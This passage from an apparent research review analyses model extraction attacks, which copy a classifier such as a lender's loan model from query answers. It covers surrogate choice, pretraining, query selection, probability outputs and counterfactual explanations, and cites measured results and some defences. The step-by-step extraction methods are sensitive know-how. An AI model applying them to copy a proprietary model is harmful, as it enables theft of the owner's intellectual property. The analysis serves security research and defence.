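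ResNet-18 can also copy a ResNet-34 classifier of CIFAR-10 far better than this. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 surrogate needed only 45,000 real photographs to reach 93.4% fidelity to a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, although the surrogate was pretrained. Yuan and colleagues put the number of queries for CIFAR-10 at about 750 million, so a shortage of labels can't explain the failure either. In their attack, the surrogate also shapes the queries, so ResNet-18 may have led to less useful training images. The experiment can't separate that effect from any limit on what ResNet-18 could learn.

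### Matching the target's family

A surrogate's form can matter as much as its capacity. Suppose a lender scores income and savings from 0 to 1, applicants are spread evenly over both scores, and the lender accepts only people who score above 0.5 on both. A decision tree with two tests can copy this rule exactly, but even the best straight-line boundary misclassifies 8.3% of applicants.

Now suppose the lender accepts anyone whose two scores add up to more than 1. Logistic regression can copy this rule exactly, but a tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with steps. A tree that divides applicants into two equal income bands and sets one savings threshold in each disagrees with the lender on 12.5% of applicants. With 16 bands and 32 leaves, it still disagrees on 1.6%. Both kinds of surrogate are simple, and which one copies better depends on the lender's rule.

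*From Counterfactuals to Trees* tests this on real tabular data, including German Credit, credit-card customer records and US criminal justice records. The targets were decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees. The researchers gave the attacker each answer along with a counterfactual, which is a similar input that the target puts in a different class. They trained three surrogates on the answers and counterfactuals: a neural network, a model from the target's family with default settings, and a model from that family with exactly the target's settings.

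Surrogates from the target's model family copied both trees and forests better than the neural network did. Knowing the target's exact settings gave no further advantage. The loan attacker would therefore benefit more from learning that the lender uses a tree than from learning how deep the tree is.

The query budgets ranged from moderate to large. The researchers allowed 50 queries for each node of a target tree, counting both tests and leaves. A full tree of depth 4 has 31 nodes and so gets 1,550 queries, while a full tree of depth 10 would get more than 100,000. The researchers averaged the results over five random seeds, so the ranking depends less on a single lucky run than most of the image results do. But the family advantage need not come from low capacity, since a random forest can be very flexible.

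Knowledge of the family also makes stronger attacks possible. The same paper introduces an attack that assumes only that each part of the target's boundary is a threshold on a single feature. It proceeds as follows:

1. Query the centre of a region of the input space.
2. Ask for the nearest input in that region that the target puts in another class.
3. Split the region at the thresholds this input reveals, and repeat the process in each part.
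4. Stop dividing a part once it contains no change of class.

When every part is finished, the copy agrees with the target on every possible input. Its fidelity also rose faster with the number of queries than the trained surrogates' did. But the attack depends on the target returning the nearest such input, and the loan classifier returns only a class.

For image classifiers, matching the architecture seems to matter much less. Oliynyk and colleagues found that SimpleNet was the worst of the three surrogates even when the target was also a SimpleNet. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, ResNet-34 trailed ResNet-18 by the most, 3.8 points, when the target was also a ResNet-34. Yuan and colleagues attacked LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, and obtained 92.0% accuracy with a LeNet-5 surrogate but 98.1% with a ResNet-18. Two neural networks with different architectures may have much more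 similar decision boundaries than a neural network and a tree.

The target's training may matter more than its architecture. When Oliynyk and colleagues queried 45,000 artificial images, the SimpleNet surrogate had a fidelity of about 68% to each of the two targets trained from scratch, but only 51% to the pretrained one. They conclude that an attacker should train the surrogate in the same way as the target, but their own figures don't support this as a general rule. With the same images, the pretrained ResNet-18 surrogate had a fidelity of 77% to 79% to the targets trained from scratch. The two surrogates also differ in architecture, but an attacker who chose SimpleNet to match the target's training would have got a worse copy.

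### Logistic regression and networks on the same answers

None of these five studies trained a logistic regression surrogate. Results for other linear surrogates can't substitute, because both Gaikwad and Magara et al. used them to copy linear targets, where approximation error is zero. The ResNet experiments make it plausible that a surrogate's capacity matters, but the loan attacker is choosing between surrogates that differ far more in size and form than the ResNets do.

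A direct test would train logistic regression, a tree and several neural networks on the same hard labels, with query budgets from about 50 to 5,000. It would need linear, tree and neural targets, because with only one kind of target, the surrogate that shares its form has an advantage at every budget. All the networks would need to be trained from scratch, with pretrained versions compared separately. Reporting how often each surrogate matches the labels it was trained on would reveal poor training, and repeating every attack with new queries and random seeds would show which differences are larger than chance would explain.

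The loan attacker can run a small version of this test without extra queries by training each candidate on the same 500 answers and comparing cross-validated agreement. If the lender's rule required both scores to exceed 0.5, logistic regression would match at most about 92% of held-out answers on average, while a small tree could come close to 100%, a difference large enough to detect with 500 answers.

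## Pretraining and unlabelled data in place of queries

With 1,000 answers, the pretrained ResNets copied CIFAR-10 classifiers far better than the smaller SimpleNet, which started from random parameters. A pretrained surrogate can work with few answers because it has already learned most of what it needs from other data. Its early layers turn a photograph into numbers, called features, that reflect properties such as edges, textures and shapes. Its last layer works like a logistic regression on these features. If the features already separate the target's classes, the attacker needs answers only to set the last layer's weights.

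### Training the whole network or only its last layer

The surrogates in Raj and Varma's *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) included ViT-L/16, an image network with about 303 million parameters. It computes 1,024 features for each photograph, so a last layer for ten classes has 10,250 parameters. An attacker with 5,000 query answers could train such a network in three ways.

| Method | Starting values | Parameters that training adjusts | Parameters per answer |
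|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Random | 303 million | About 61,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Pretrained | 303 million | About 61,000 |
| Linear layer on frozen features | Pretrained, except in the last layer | 10,250 | About 2 |

Fine-tuning can change every parameter, but usually in small steps, so the parameters tend to stay close to their pretrained values. With frozen features, the attacker trains only the last layer and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Raj and Varma did this with ViT-L/16.

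A surrogate with frozen features has many parameters, but its capacity, the number of labellings that the model and its training procedure can fit, is low. Training can't adjust the frozen parameters to fit the target's labels, so the surrogate amounts to a logistic regression on 1,024 pretrained features.

It is still more flexible than logistic regression on the loan classifier's 20 features. With two classes, its VC dimension is 1,025 instead of 21, so it could match any labelling of 500 inputs in general position. It may avoid overfitting if the features keep the classes well apart. Suppose the feature vectors lie within a distance R of their centre, and the attacker considers only flat boundaries that stay at least γ away from every input. These boundaries can shatter at most about R²/γ² + 1 inputs, however many features there are. If R is five times γ, the limit is 26, close to the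 VC dimension of logistic regression on the loan data. But if the target gives different classes to inputs with similar features, no boundary with a wide margin fits its answers, and the attacker loses this protection against overfitting.

An attacker can also use the queried labels to choose among several pretrained networks with little risk of overfitting. Picking the best of eight takes only three bits, while 500 hard labels supply up to 500 bits.

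However, freezing the pretrained features can raise the approximation error. If the target sorts photographs of houses by the condition of the roof, and the frozen features contain little information about roofs, more answers from the target won't help. Fine-tuning can adapt the features, but it needs enough answers to do so reliably.

### Graph classifiers copied with 100 queries

*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) compared freezing with full training, using the same surrogate architecture and query budget for both. The target models classified linked items, such as Reddit posts or scientists who have written papers together. The surrogate had an encoder, which computed features from an item and its neighbours, and a small network that assigned the class. The attacker received 100 hard labels for randomly chosen items.

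In one version the researchers trained both the encoder and the small network. In the other they gave the encoder random parameters, froze it and trained only the small network. The table shows fidelity averaged over three runs.

| Data set | Both parts trained | Encoder frozen at random values |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 47.0% | 77.0% |
| CS (co-authors) | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Physics (co-authors) | 91.1% | 87.8% |
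| Photo (products) | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 71.0% | 71.4% |

The frozen encoder was never trained, so its 30-point advantage on Reddit can't come from pretraining. Its features were useful because its design combines each item's data with its neighbours', and linked items often share a class. This is some of the most direct evidence that restricting what a surrogate can fit improves fidelity when there are few answers. But freezing made almost no difference on two of the data sets and reduced fidelity on Physics, where the random features apparently missed something that could be learned from 100 answers. Poor training of the full surrogate could also explain part of the gap on Reddit.

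Unlabelled data helped even when the attacker had only ten answers from the target. In these experiments, the attacker had the whole graph without its labels and first trained the encoder on it using tasks that need no answers. On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, this raised one kind of surrogate's accuracy from 37.8% to 63.3%.

Access to the whole graph is a generous assumption. In *Dagger*, Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026) report that the public code for several earlier attacks gave the attacker the full graph, which inflated the results. They limited the attacker to 5% of the items and the links among them. On Cora, another network of papers, that leaves about 135 of 2,708 items, many with no links. Their attack first trains the whole surrogate, then freezes the encoder and adjusts only the last part. They report up to 18.16% higher fidelity than the strongest earlier attack, with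 about a twelfth of the queries.

### Foundation models as surrogates

A foundation model, such as ViT-L/16, is a network pretrained on a very large general data set so that others can adapt it. Raj and Varma tested such models as surrogates with 5,000 hard-label queries, keeping 10% of them for validation. The queries were ordinary ImageNet photographs, not images from the target's training data.

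Against a ResNet-18 trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, three of the surrogates scored as follows.

| Surrogate | Parameters in total | Layers trained on the answers | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 21 million | All | 64.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 303 million | Last only | 73.2% |
| ViT-B/16 CLIP | 86 million | Last only | 77.1% |

Both foundation models beat the ResNet-34. They have many more parameters in total but had far fewer to fit, which is consistent with the capacity argument. The three surrogates learned from different data, though, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fitting fewer parameters from the quality of the pretraining. The largest surrogate didn't do best, so total size was not the deciding factor. However, on Indoor-67 (indoor scenes) and Caltech-256 (objects in 256 classes), the ResNet-34 matched or beat the foundation models when the target was small.

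Raj and Varma also conclude that targets built from foundation models are easier to steal. In their main example, the ViT-L/16 surrogate reached 94.3% fidelity to a ViT-L/16 target and 73.2% to the ResNet-18. But in both cases the owner had trained only the target's last layer, which left the ResNet with poor accuracy. Their other CIFAR-10 results look different.

| Target | Layers the owner trained | Target's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity |
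|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Last only | 82.0% | 88.9% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | All | 97.4% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Last only | 94.1% | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | All | 98.3% | 91.5% | 91.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | Last only | 97.6% | 94.5% | 94.3% |

After the owner trained every layer of the ResNet-34, the surrogate copied it about as well as it copied the ViT-L/16. Much of the apparent ease of copying foundation models therefore seems to come from their higher accuracy.

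The weaker ResNet-34 target also shows a drawback of pretraining for an attacker who wants fidelity. The surrogate was seven points more accurate than this target, yet disagreed with it on 22% of photographs. Pretrained features can make the true classes easy to separate, so the surrogate is often right where the target is wrong.

### Learning from inputs without answers

An attacker may hold many more inputs than the query budget covers. Semi-supervised learning uses the labelled inputs together with the unlabelled ones. Jagielski and colleagues applied a method called MixMatch to extraction. In outline, it repeats these steps:

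1. Make altered copies of each photograph, for example by shifting or mirroring it, which shouldn't change its class.
2. For each unlabelled photograph, average the surrogate's predicted probabilities over the copies.
3. Sharpen the average so that it favours the likeliest class, and use the result as a guessed label. One way is to square each probability and rescale them to add up to 1.
4. Mix random pairs of examples. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the new input is λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and the same weights combine the two labels.
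5. Adjust the surrogate to fit the mixed examples, with separate penalties for mismatches with the target's answers and with the guessed labels.

Suppose the surrogate gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 on one copy and 0.5 on another, with the remaining probability on "dog". The averages are 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". Sharpening raises the guess for "cat" to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. All copies of the photograph share this guess, so training penalises a surrogate that gives them different predictions.

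The guessed labels help because they rule out many surrogates that match the target's answers, even though the guesses contain no new information from the target and early ones may be wrong. A surrogate that assigns different classes to a photograph and its mirror image can match every answer, but it will fit the guessed labels badly. Mixing also discourages abrupt class changes between examples. The method therefore lowers the surrogate's effective capacity without removing any parameters.

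Jagielski and colleagues tested MixMatch in 2019 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN's house numbers. They ran each attack five times. The table shows fidelity.

| Data set | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Queried photographs only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| SVHN | Queried photographs only | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
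| SVHN | MixMatch | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.6% |

On both data sets, MixMatch reached higher fidelity with 250 queries than ordinary training did with 4,000. Its advantage was largest with the fewest queries. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 35 points at 250 queries to less than seven at 4,000. A deep surrogate trained from scratch can therefore copy a classifier well from 250 queries, so a budget this small does not necessarily require a small network.

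But this attacker held every photograph in the target's training set, 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 73,257 for SVHN, and lacked only the labels. The loan attacker's equivalent would be a copy of the lender's records without the repayment column. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with fewer photographs or with photographs from another source.

### How much the attacker already knew

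A surrogate's good score after few queries may reflect the attacker's prior knowledge more than the target's answers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, tested a surrogate before it had received any labels from the target. They used an image generator to make pictures of each class from prompts such as "a photo of a church", and pretrained a ResNet-18 on them. Then they sent some of the pictures to the target and trained the surrogate further on the target's hard labels.

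On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was 80.6% accurate with no queries. After 5,000 queries against a ResNet-34 target, its accuracy was 81.5% according to the paper's results table, but 87% according to the text. If the table is right, the first 5,000 answers added less than one point. After 200,000 queries, accuracy was 87.9%. The paper compares the attack with others that start without the generator's pictures and are still near 10% at 5,000 queries, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Most of that difference comes from what the generator supplied before the attack began.

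These scores measure accuracy, but they also imply a minimum fidelity. If the target is about 93% accurate, a surrogate that is 80.6% accurate must agree with it on at least 73% of inputs, even if the surrogate has never received an answer from the target.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that many extraction attacks depend mainly on the attacker's access to data like the target's, and that the target does little more than label the data. The paper tests this on image and language classifiers.

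In their basic experiment, the attacker held part of the target's training set and queried the target only on those inputs. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the surrogate was 79.2% accurate, and with 50% it was 92.1%, against 95.5% for the target. When the researchers replaced the target's answers with the true labels, accuracy was almost the same, whether those answers had been soft or hard labels. With 30% of the data, the surrogate also learned no faster from the target's answers than from the true labels.

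They also gave the attacker extra inputs from other sources. An attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set improved by up to 50%, but one with half of the training set improved by at most 1.4%. To test why the extra inputs helped, the researchers modified the target to return plausible but false answers whenever its confidence was low, as it tends to be on unfamiliar inputs. The benefit mostly disappeared, and in some cases the extra queries made the surrogate worse. The exceptions were some text queries that resembled the target's own data.

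An attacker who uses the target only as a source of labels may get a classifier for less money by buying labels elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400. An attack with 20 million artificial queries would be cheaper only if each query cost less than about $0.00012.

Their experiments measure accuracy, so they don't show that true labels are as good as the target's answers for fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues measured fidelity in a larger experiment. The target was an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and the attacker used about 130,000 ImageNet photographs. The surrogate learned either from ImageNet's public labels or from the target's answers. In some runs the attacker also trained it to predict which of four angles a photograph had been rotated by, a task that needs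 no labels. The table gives top-5 fidelity, a looser measure based on the five most likely classes, for the larger of two surrogates.

| Labels | Without the rotation task | With the rotation task |
|---|---|---|
| Public ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 86.3% |
| Target's answers | 86.4% | 88.2% |

Training on the target's answers instead of public labels raised fidelity by only 1.4 to 1.9 points. Training on the rotation task with unlabelled photographs raised it by about as much. The objection therefore holds for fidelity too on these targets, at least by this looser measure.

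It applies less to the loan classifier, because nobody can buy a new applicant's true label. That label depends on several years of payments, and an applicant whom every lender rejects never has a loan to repay. True labels also don't show which good customers this lender turns away. Shafran and colleagues make a similar exception for medical data, where labels are expensive and querying the target may be the cheapest way to get them.

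Prior knowledge can also distort a comparison of simple and complex surrogates, as it did with SimpleNet and the ResNets. The comparison is fairer when both surrogates use the same pretrained features, in which case the simple surrogate is the linear layer. If a surrogate can make predictions before the target has answered any queries, its curve of fidelity against query budget should start at zero queries, so that readers can see how much of the fidelity came from the target.

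### Pretrained models for tables

Networks such as TabPFN are pretrained for tabular data, but their features work differently from an image network's. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined how three of these networks turn labelled rows into predictions on 49 data sets. TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote among the labelled rows, giving the most weight to those it treats as most similar to the new row. When the researchers made all the rows count equally at the layer where this vote takes place, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%. Another model, TabICLv2, behaves as if it averages the features of the labelled rows in each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the new row.

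Fitting a linear layer to frozen features therefore works for one of these models but not the other.

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of a linear layer on its final features |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 61.7% |

Even TabICLv2's linear layer is less simple than the one on image features, because the network processes the labelled rows before it computes its final features. Those features therefore depend on the labels the target returned.

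Fixed parameters don't guarantee that TabPFN has low capacity. Predicting the class of the most similar row also involves no fitted parameters, yet it can match any labelling of distinct rows. The loan attacker could check capacity without queries by giving the 500 applications random classes and counting how many each surrogate reproduces. A surrogate that reproduces nearly all of them can fit almost anything, although it may still predict well when the labels follow a pattern.

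Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used the pretrained models TabPFNv2 and TabICL as surrogates, but only to craft inputs that mislead other models. They gave the surrogates up to 10,000 rows of original training data with true labels rather than a target's answers, and measured how well the attacks transferred, not how closely the surrogates matched a target. On a set of credit records, a random forest correctly recognised 64.6% of the applicants in the class the attack aimed at. Inputs altered with TabPFNv2 reduced this to 30.8%, while those altered with seven other surrogates gave between 6.5% and 55.4%. The result shows that an attacker can use such a model as a surrogate with little effort, but not how well it would copy a lender's model from 500 answers.

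### When the help is missing

Some of these methods rely on knowledge that attackers have about photographs but not about loan applications. A mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat, but an attacker doesn't know which changes to an application would leave the lender's answer the same. Raising an applicant's income by 2% probably won't change the answer unless it crosses one of the lender's thresholds. Mixing examples is also awkward with categories, because a blend of homeowner and tenant doesn't describe a real applicant.

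Attackers without real inputs sometimes train a generator to produce synthetic ones. *TabKD* (2026) notes that these attacks work well on images but may fall short on tables, where features are of mixed types and the target is often a tree ensemble. Training many of these generators relies on how a small change in the input would alter the target's output, but a tree's output doesn't change until an input crosses a threshold.

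Unusual features can rule out a pretrained model. Djilani and colleagues had to exclude a malware data set with 24,222 features and another with 756, because the models they tested accept at most 500. Pretraining on everyday photographs may help little if the target's inputs are signals from a factory's own sensors. Shi and colleagues' method also needs class names that an image generator can use, so it fails against a service that returns only codes such as "type 7".

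If the input format is private, the attacker may not know what the features are. Jagielski and colleagues note that an attacker can usually discover the classes by sending queries, but the features are harder to infer. In their early tests, this did not seem to be a serious obstacle, though they left a full study to later work. If the lender adds a risk score from its own account records to each application, an outsider cannot calculate that score or find it in another bank's data.

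Related data can also make a surrogate less accurate. A surrogate trained on another bank's records might learn that homeowners are safe borrowers when this lender ignores home ownership. To check whether such data help, an attacker can train one surrogate with them and one without, then use cross-validation to compare how often each agrees with the lender's 500 answers.

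## How the form of the answers and the choice of queries change the number needed

A budget of 500 queries can be more than enough or far too small, depending on what each answer contains and how well the attacker chooses the inputs. The loan attacker sees only a class, but if the lender used logistic regression and also returned exact probabilities, 21 queries would be enough for a perfect copy.

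### From 21 queries to several hundred

Suppose the lender's classifier is a logistic regression with 20 weights and a constant b, and it returns the probability p that an applicant repays. Rearranging the formula for p gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker can calculate the left side from the answer, so each answer gives a linear equation in 21 unknowns. Querying an applicant with zero for every feature reveals b. Setting income to 1 and leaving the rest at zero then reveals the weight on income, and 19 similar queries reveal the other weights. Twenty-one real applications also work if their equations are linearly independent. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions for several two-class data sets. With 41 queries on average and 113 at most, their copies agreed with the targets on all test data and all uniformly random inputs.

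The 21 equations have a solution even if the lender uses some other kind of model, so the attacker should check the surrogate with a 22nd query. If the surrogate doesn't predict the returned probability exactly, the lender isn't using a logistic regression on these features.

A hard label shows only which side of the boundary an applicant is on. For a target with a VC dimension of d, it takes about d/ε random queries with hard labels to reduce the surrogate's disagreement with the target to ε, while well-chosen queries can reduce it that far in about d log₂(1/ε). The table applies these rates to the lender's logistic regression.

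| Answer | Choice of queries | Queries needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | Any 21 applicants in general position | 21 | Perfect copy |
| Class only | Random applicants | 21/0.05 = 420 | 95% fidelity |
| Class only | Chosen to locate the boundary | 21 × log₂(20) ≈ 91 | 95% fidelity |

The two figures for hard labels leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so they are only orders of magnitude.

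Choosing queries can reduce the number needed, as an example with one feature shows. The lender that looks only at income accepts anyone with 48 or more. An attacker who knows there is a single threshold between 0 and 100 can query 50, then 25, 37.5, 43.75 and 46.875, each time halving the interval that contains the threshold. Five answers narrow it to between 46.875 and 50. A surrogate that puts its threshold at the midpoint has a fidelity of 99.6%. With random incomes, the attacker would need about 60 queries to get an interval that short on average.

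Tramèr and colleagues needed far more queries to copy the same logistic regressions from hard labels than from probabilities. An older attack by Lowd and Meek, which searches along lines through the input space for points on the decision boundary, needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. Tramèr and colleagues' own method, which repeatedly retrains a surrogate and queries near its boundary, reached 99% fidelity with 827 queries, or about 20 for each parameter of the target. At the same ratio, the loan attacker could copy a logistic regression almost perfectly with 420 chosen queries, which is within the budget.

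### Why probabilities reduce overfitting

Soft labels also help flexible surrogates, for which there may be no simple equations to solve. Fewer surrogates match all the answers because a soft label specifies the value the surrogate must output, while a hard label specifies only which side of 50% the output must be on.

Suppose the income lender returns a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 48)/10)), which is about 43% for an income of 45 and 77% for an income of 60. With hard labels alone, the threshold could be anywhere between these two incomes, but the exact probabilities place a logistic surrogate's threshold at 48. A flexible surrogate could still match all the probabilities and predict "defaults" in a band between 70 and 80. But its output would have to fall from 77% at 60 to below 50% in the band, then rise to 98.5% at 90. A penalty on large weights discourages such abrupt changes.

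Hard labels can also lead to large weights. If a surrogate can match every hard label, the usual training loss keeps falling as its outputs approach 0% and 100%, so the weights keep growing unless regularisation or early stopping prevents it. With soft labels strictly between 0% and 100%, the loss is lowest when the outputs equal the labels and rises if they go past them.

Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with 2,225 parameters that sorted census records into five classes. Using 1,112 soft-label answers, they trained a surrogate with the same architecture that reached 98.2% fidelity on test data. They had about half as many answers as parameters, but each answer contained five probabilities that add up to 1, which gave four independent numbers. They therefore had about twice as many equations as unknowns.

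Across all the multiclass data sets, surrogate networks with the target's architecture reached more than 99.9% fidelity after an average of 5,410 queries that returned class probabilities (soft labels). When queries returned only the predicted class (hard labels), fidelity was 99.2% after an average of 108,200 queries. The experiment doesn't show how much probabilities would help a surrogate with a different architecture.

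### Rounding and hiding the probabilities

A service that needs to show probabilities can round them. Rounding makes the attacker's equations slightly wrong, and how much this affects the copy depends on which inputs the attacker queries. If the income lender rounds to whole percentages, incomes of 45 and 60 return 43% and 77%, which put the threshold at 47.8 instead of 48. Incomes of 10 and 90 return 2% and 99%, which put it at 46.7. The second estimate is worse because near 0% and 100%, a small change in the probability corresponds to a large change in w·x + b. An answer rounded to exactly 100% gives no usable equation.

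For multiclass logistic regressions, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference to their attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than their best attack with hard labels. Rounding to whole percentages therefore protects these models much less than hiding the probabilities does.

Rounding affects attacks on decision trees differently because all applicants who reach the same leaf receive the same probability. The attack uses that probability to identify the leaf, and rounding makes some leaves indistinguishable. For two of the trees, the attack did not weaken until the service rounded to two decimal places, but for other classification trees, rounding to three or four places severely weakened it.

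Some services also accepted applications with missing values, which made trees easier to copy. An attacker can leave features blank to find out which feature the tree tests next. This reduced the number of queries needed to copy a tree trained on tax data from 101,057 to 29,609. A lender can prevent this by rejecting incomplete applications, with little inconvenience to honest users.

### Choosing queries with an unreliable surrogate

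In a common form of active learning, the attacker trains a surrogate on a few random queries, finds inputs on which the surrogate is least certain, sends those to the target and retrains. The attacker can choose inputs from a collection of real ones or make up new ones. Binary search needs made-up inputs, because few collections contain applicants who differ only in income.

The selection method can waste queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues improved on the retraining attack by generating random candidates, scoring them with the current surrogate and sending only the one nearest the surrogate's boundary. Scoring uses no queries, whereas the earlier attack used several on each search along a line. They report that this made extraction 5 to 224 times as efficient for kernel support vector machines, which can have curved boundaries. For a linear target with 64 features, another of their methods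 used 900 hard labels to bring the surrogate's weight vector within a distance of 0.0001 of the target's, with both scaled to length 1. This distance does not directly give fidelity.

An overfitted surrogate is a poor guide to where to query. The flexible surrogate that matched five incomes but had two false bands switches class at 15, 25, 50, 70 and 80. Only the switch at 50 is near the lender's threshold, so an attacker who queries near every switch makes four out of five queries where the target has no boundary. Such queries may also correct the errors slowly. If the attacker queries 70 and learns that the lender accepts that income, a surrogate can match the answer by moving the start of its false band to 71.

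The opposite error, being confidently wrong about a region, is harder to detect because uncertainty sampling never sends a query there. A simple surrogate can make this error too. Suppose the income lender also rejects anyone above 80. The binary search described earlier would send the same five queries and receive the same five answers, so the attacker would never see a rejected high income. The attacker's surrogate would match every answer but have a fidelity of only about 80%. Five random incomes would have had a 67% chance of including one above 80.

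Attackers can limit the risk by starting with random queries and continuing to mix some in. They can also train several surrogates and query the inputs on which these disagree, as *Army of Thieves* does, though this helps little if they all make the same error.

### Tests at small budgets

In a preprint, Gaikwad compared random queries with ActiveThief, a published attack that selects the inputs on which the surrogate is most uncertain. The comparison used the census income task described earlier, where the target and surrogate are both logistic regressions on 68 features. The table shows fidelity with hard labels, averaged over 20 runs.

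| Queries | Random | ActiveThief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.8% | 63.1% |
| 50 | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| 200 | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.5% | 99.98% |

With five queries, selecting them did worse than choosing them at random, and with 50 it was less than a point ahead. The advantage became clear only once the labels outnumbered the features. A surrogate trained on fewer labels than features gives little indication of which applicants are near the target's boundary.

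The theoretical rates overstate the benefit of choosing queries here. For 95% fidelity with 69 parameters, they give 1,380 random queries or about 300 chosen ones, a reduction of almost four-fifths. Interpolating between the query budgets tested gives roughly 420 and 210, so choosing queries only halved the number needed.

Selection may help even less when the surrogate is a neural network. At the budgets Tramèr and colleagues tested, neither querying near the surrogate's boundary nor searching along lines did much better than uniformly random inputs for these networks, even with 100 queries per parameter. Searching along lines didn't help with multiclass logistic regression either, possibly because the attacker had to divide the queries among several boundaries. Retraining on queries near the surrogate's boundary did help there, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine whether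 selection works.

Searching for the boundary can also use up a small query budget. CUTPURSE, the attack by Magara and colleagues, repeatedly halves the distance between two inputs in different classes, using eight queries per pair. With a budget of 100, it uses up to 40 queries on these searches and up to 15 on inputs chosen to be unlike those already queried. At that budget, it sometimes did worse than attacks that used neither method. With a budget of 250, it was ahead in the cases for which Magara and colleagues report this comparison.

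### Answers that reveal the boundary

A lender may return a third answer, such as "referred for manual review". Gaikwad compares two ways to decide which applications to refer. If the lender refers a random 30%, the attacker learns nothing about the boundary from those referrals, so the 420 random queries for the loan classifier would become 600. Referring the 30% closest to the boundary is more useful to honest applicants, whose borderline cases get a second look, but the attacker also learns from each referral that the boundary is near.

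According to Gaikwad, an attacker who sees only labels and random referrals needs on the order of d/ε queries in the worst case, while referrals near the boundary reduce this to d log(1/ε). For ε = 5%, these rates give 420 and 91 queries. The second rate requires the band of referred applicants to be narrow relative to ε, because a referral from a wide band leaves the boundary's position within it uncertain.

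The difference between the two rates may not matter for the loan classifier. Gaikwad notes that they match, up to constants, for linear targets when the data have a well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve, because an attacker can then locate the boundary efficiently from labels alone. The proof of the worst-case rate is also open to question, because it places the uncertainty in a few rare inputs and assumes that each query is unlikely to hit one of them. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker who draws applicants at random, but an attacker who knows which inputs are in doubt could make them up and query them directly.

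Some services explain a refusal with a counterfactual, a similar application that they would have accepted. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) describes an attack that adds each counterfactual to the surrogate's training set along with the original input and its answer. The attacker gets two labelled examples per query, one on each side of the boundary. In a two-class problem this also balances the training set, which helps when one class is rare.

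Gaikwad measured the benefit of counterfactuals on the same income task, using random queries and taking the nearest point on the other side of the boundary as the counterfactual. Fidelity was 87.6% with five queries, 90.5% with 50, 98.2% with 200 and 99.9% with 1,000. With hard labels alone, random querying needed 200 queries to reach 90.5%. Even with random queries, counterfactuals beat ActiveThief at every budget.

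The surrogate still needed hundreds of queries because its training used each counterfactual as just another labelled example, ignoring the information it gives about the boundary's direction. The shortest line from an applicant to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so one exact counterfactual gives both a point on the boundary and the direction the boundary faces. For a linear target, a single query therefore determines the whole boundary, provided the attacker knows how the service measures distance.

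Real explanations are less exact. The software that Aïvodji and colleagues used can return several counterfactuals at once, and it balances closeness to the original input against variety. For one person predicted to earn at most $50,000, one suggested change was a doctorate and a capital gain of $33,703. Such an example may be far past the boundary, and a surrogate trained on many of them learns from people unlike those it will later classify.

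Gaikwad repeated the comparison of random labels and counterfactuals on six more tasks, two with images and four with text. The preprint plots the disagreement at each budget for these tasks without giving the values, but it lists fitted rates and the ratio of queries needed to reach 98% fidelity. The ratio was about 5 for recognising sports news and for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, about 10 for telling apart two kinds of clothing, 40 for classifying question types, and 200 for both film-review sentiment and toxic comments.

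These ratios may depend on which budgets the experiment tested. The stated ratio for the income task is more than 25, but random labels reached 97.6% with 1,000 queries and counterfactuals reached 98.2% with 200, so interpolation suggests a ratio of about six. The abstract's claim that counterfactuals need up to 200 times fewer queries than a published attack, ActiveThief, is also too strong, because the factor of 200 is relative to random labels and the experiment ran ActiveThief only on the income task.

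### Explanations that rank features

Other explanations rank features by how much they mattered to a prediction. SHAP divides the prediction among the features, and LIME fits a simple model to the target's behaviour around one input. An earlier attack, Autolycus, uses these rankings to decide which features of a known input to change for the next query. To test whether the rankings help, Magara and colleagues replaced them with a random choice of features and left the rest of the attack unchanged. They did this for 30 combinations of data set and target, with targets that returned probabilities as well as classes.

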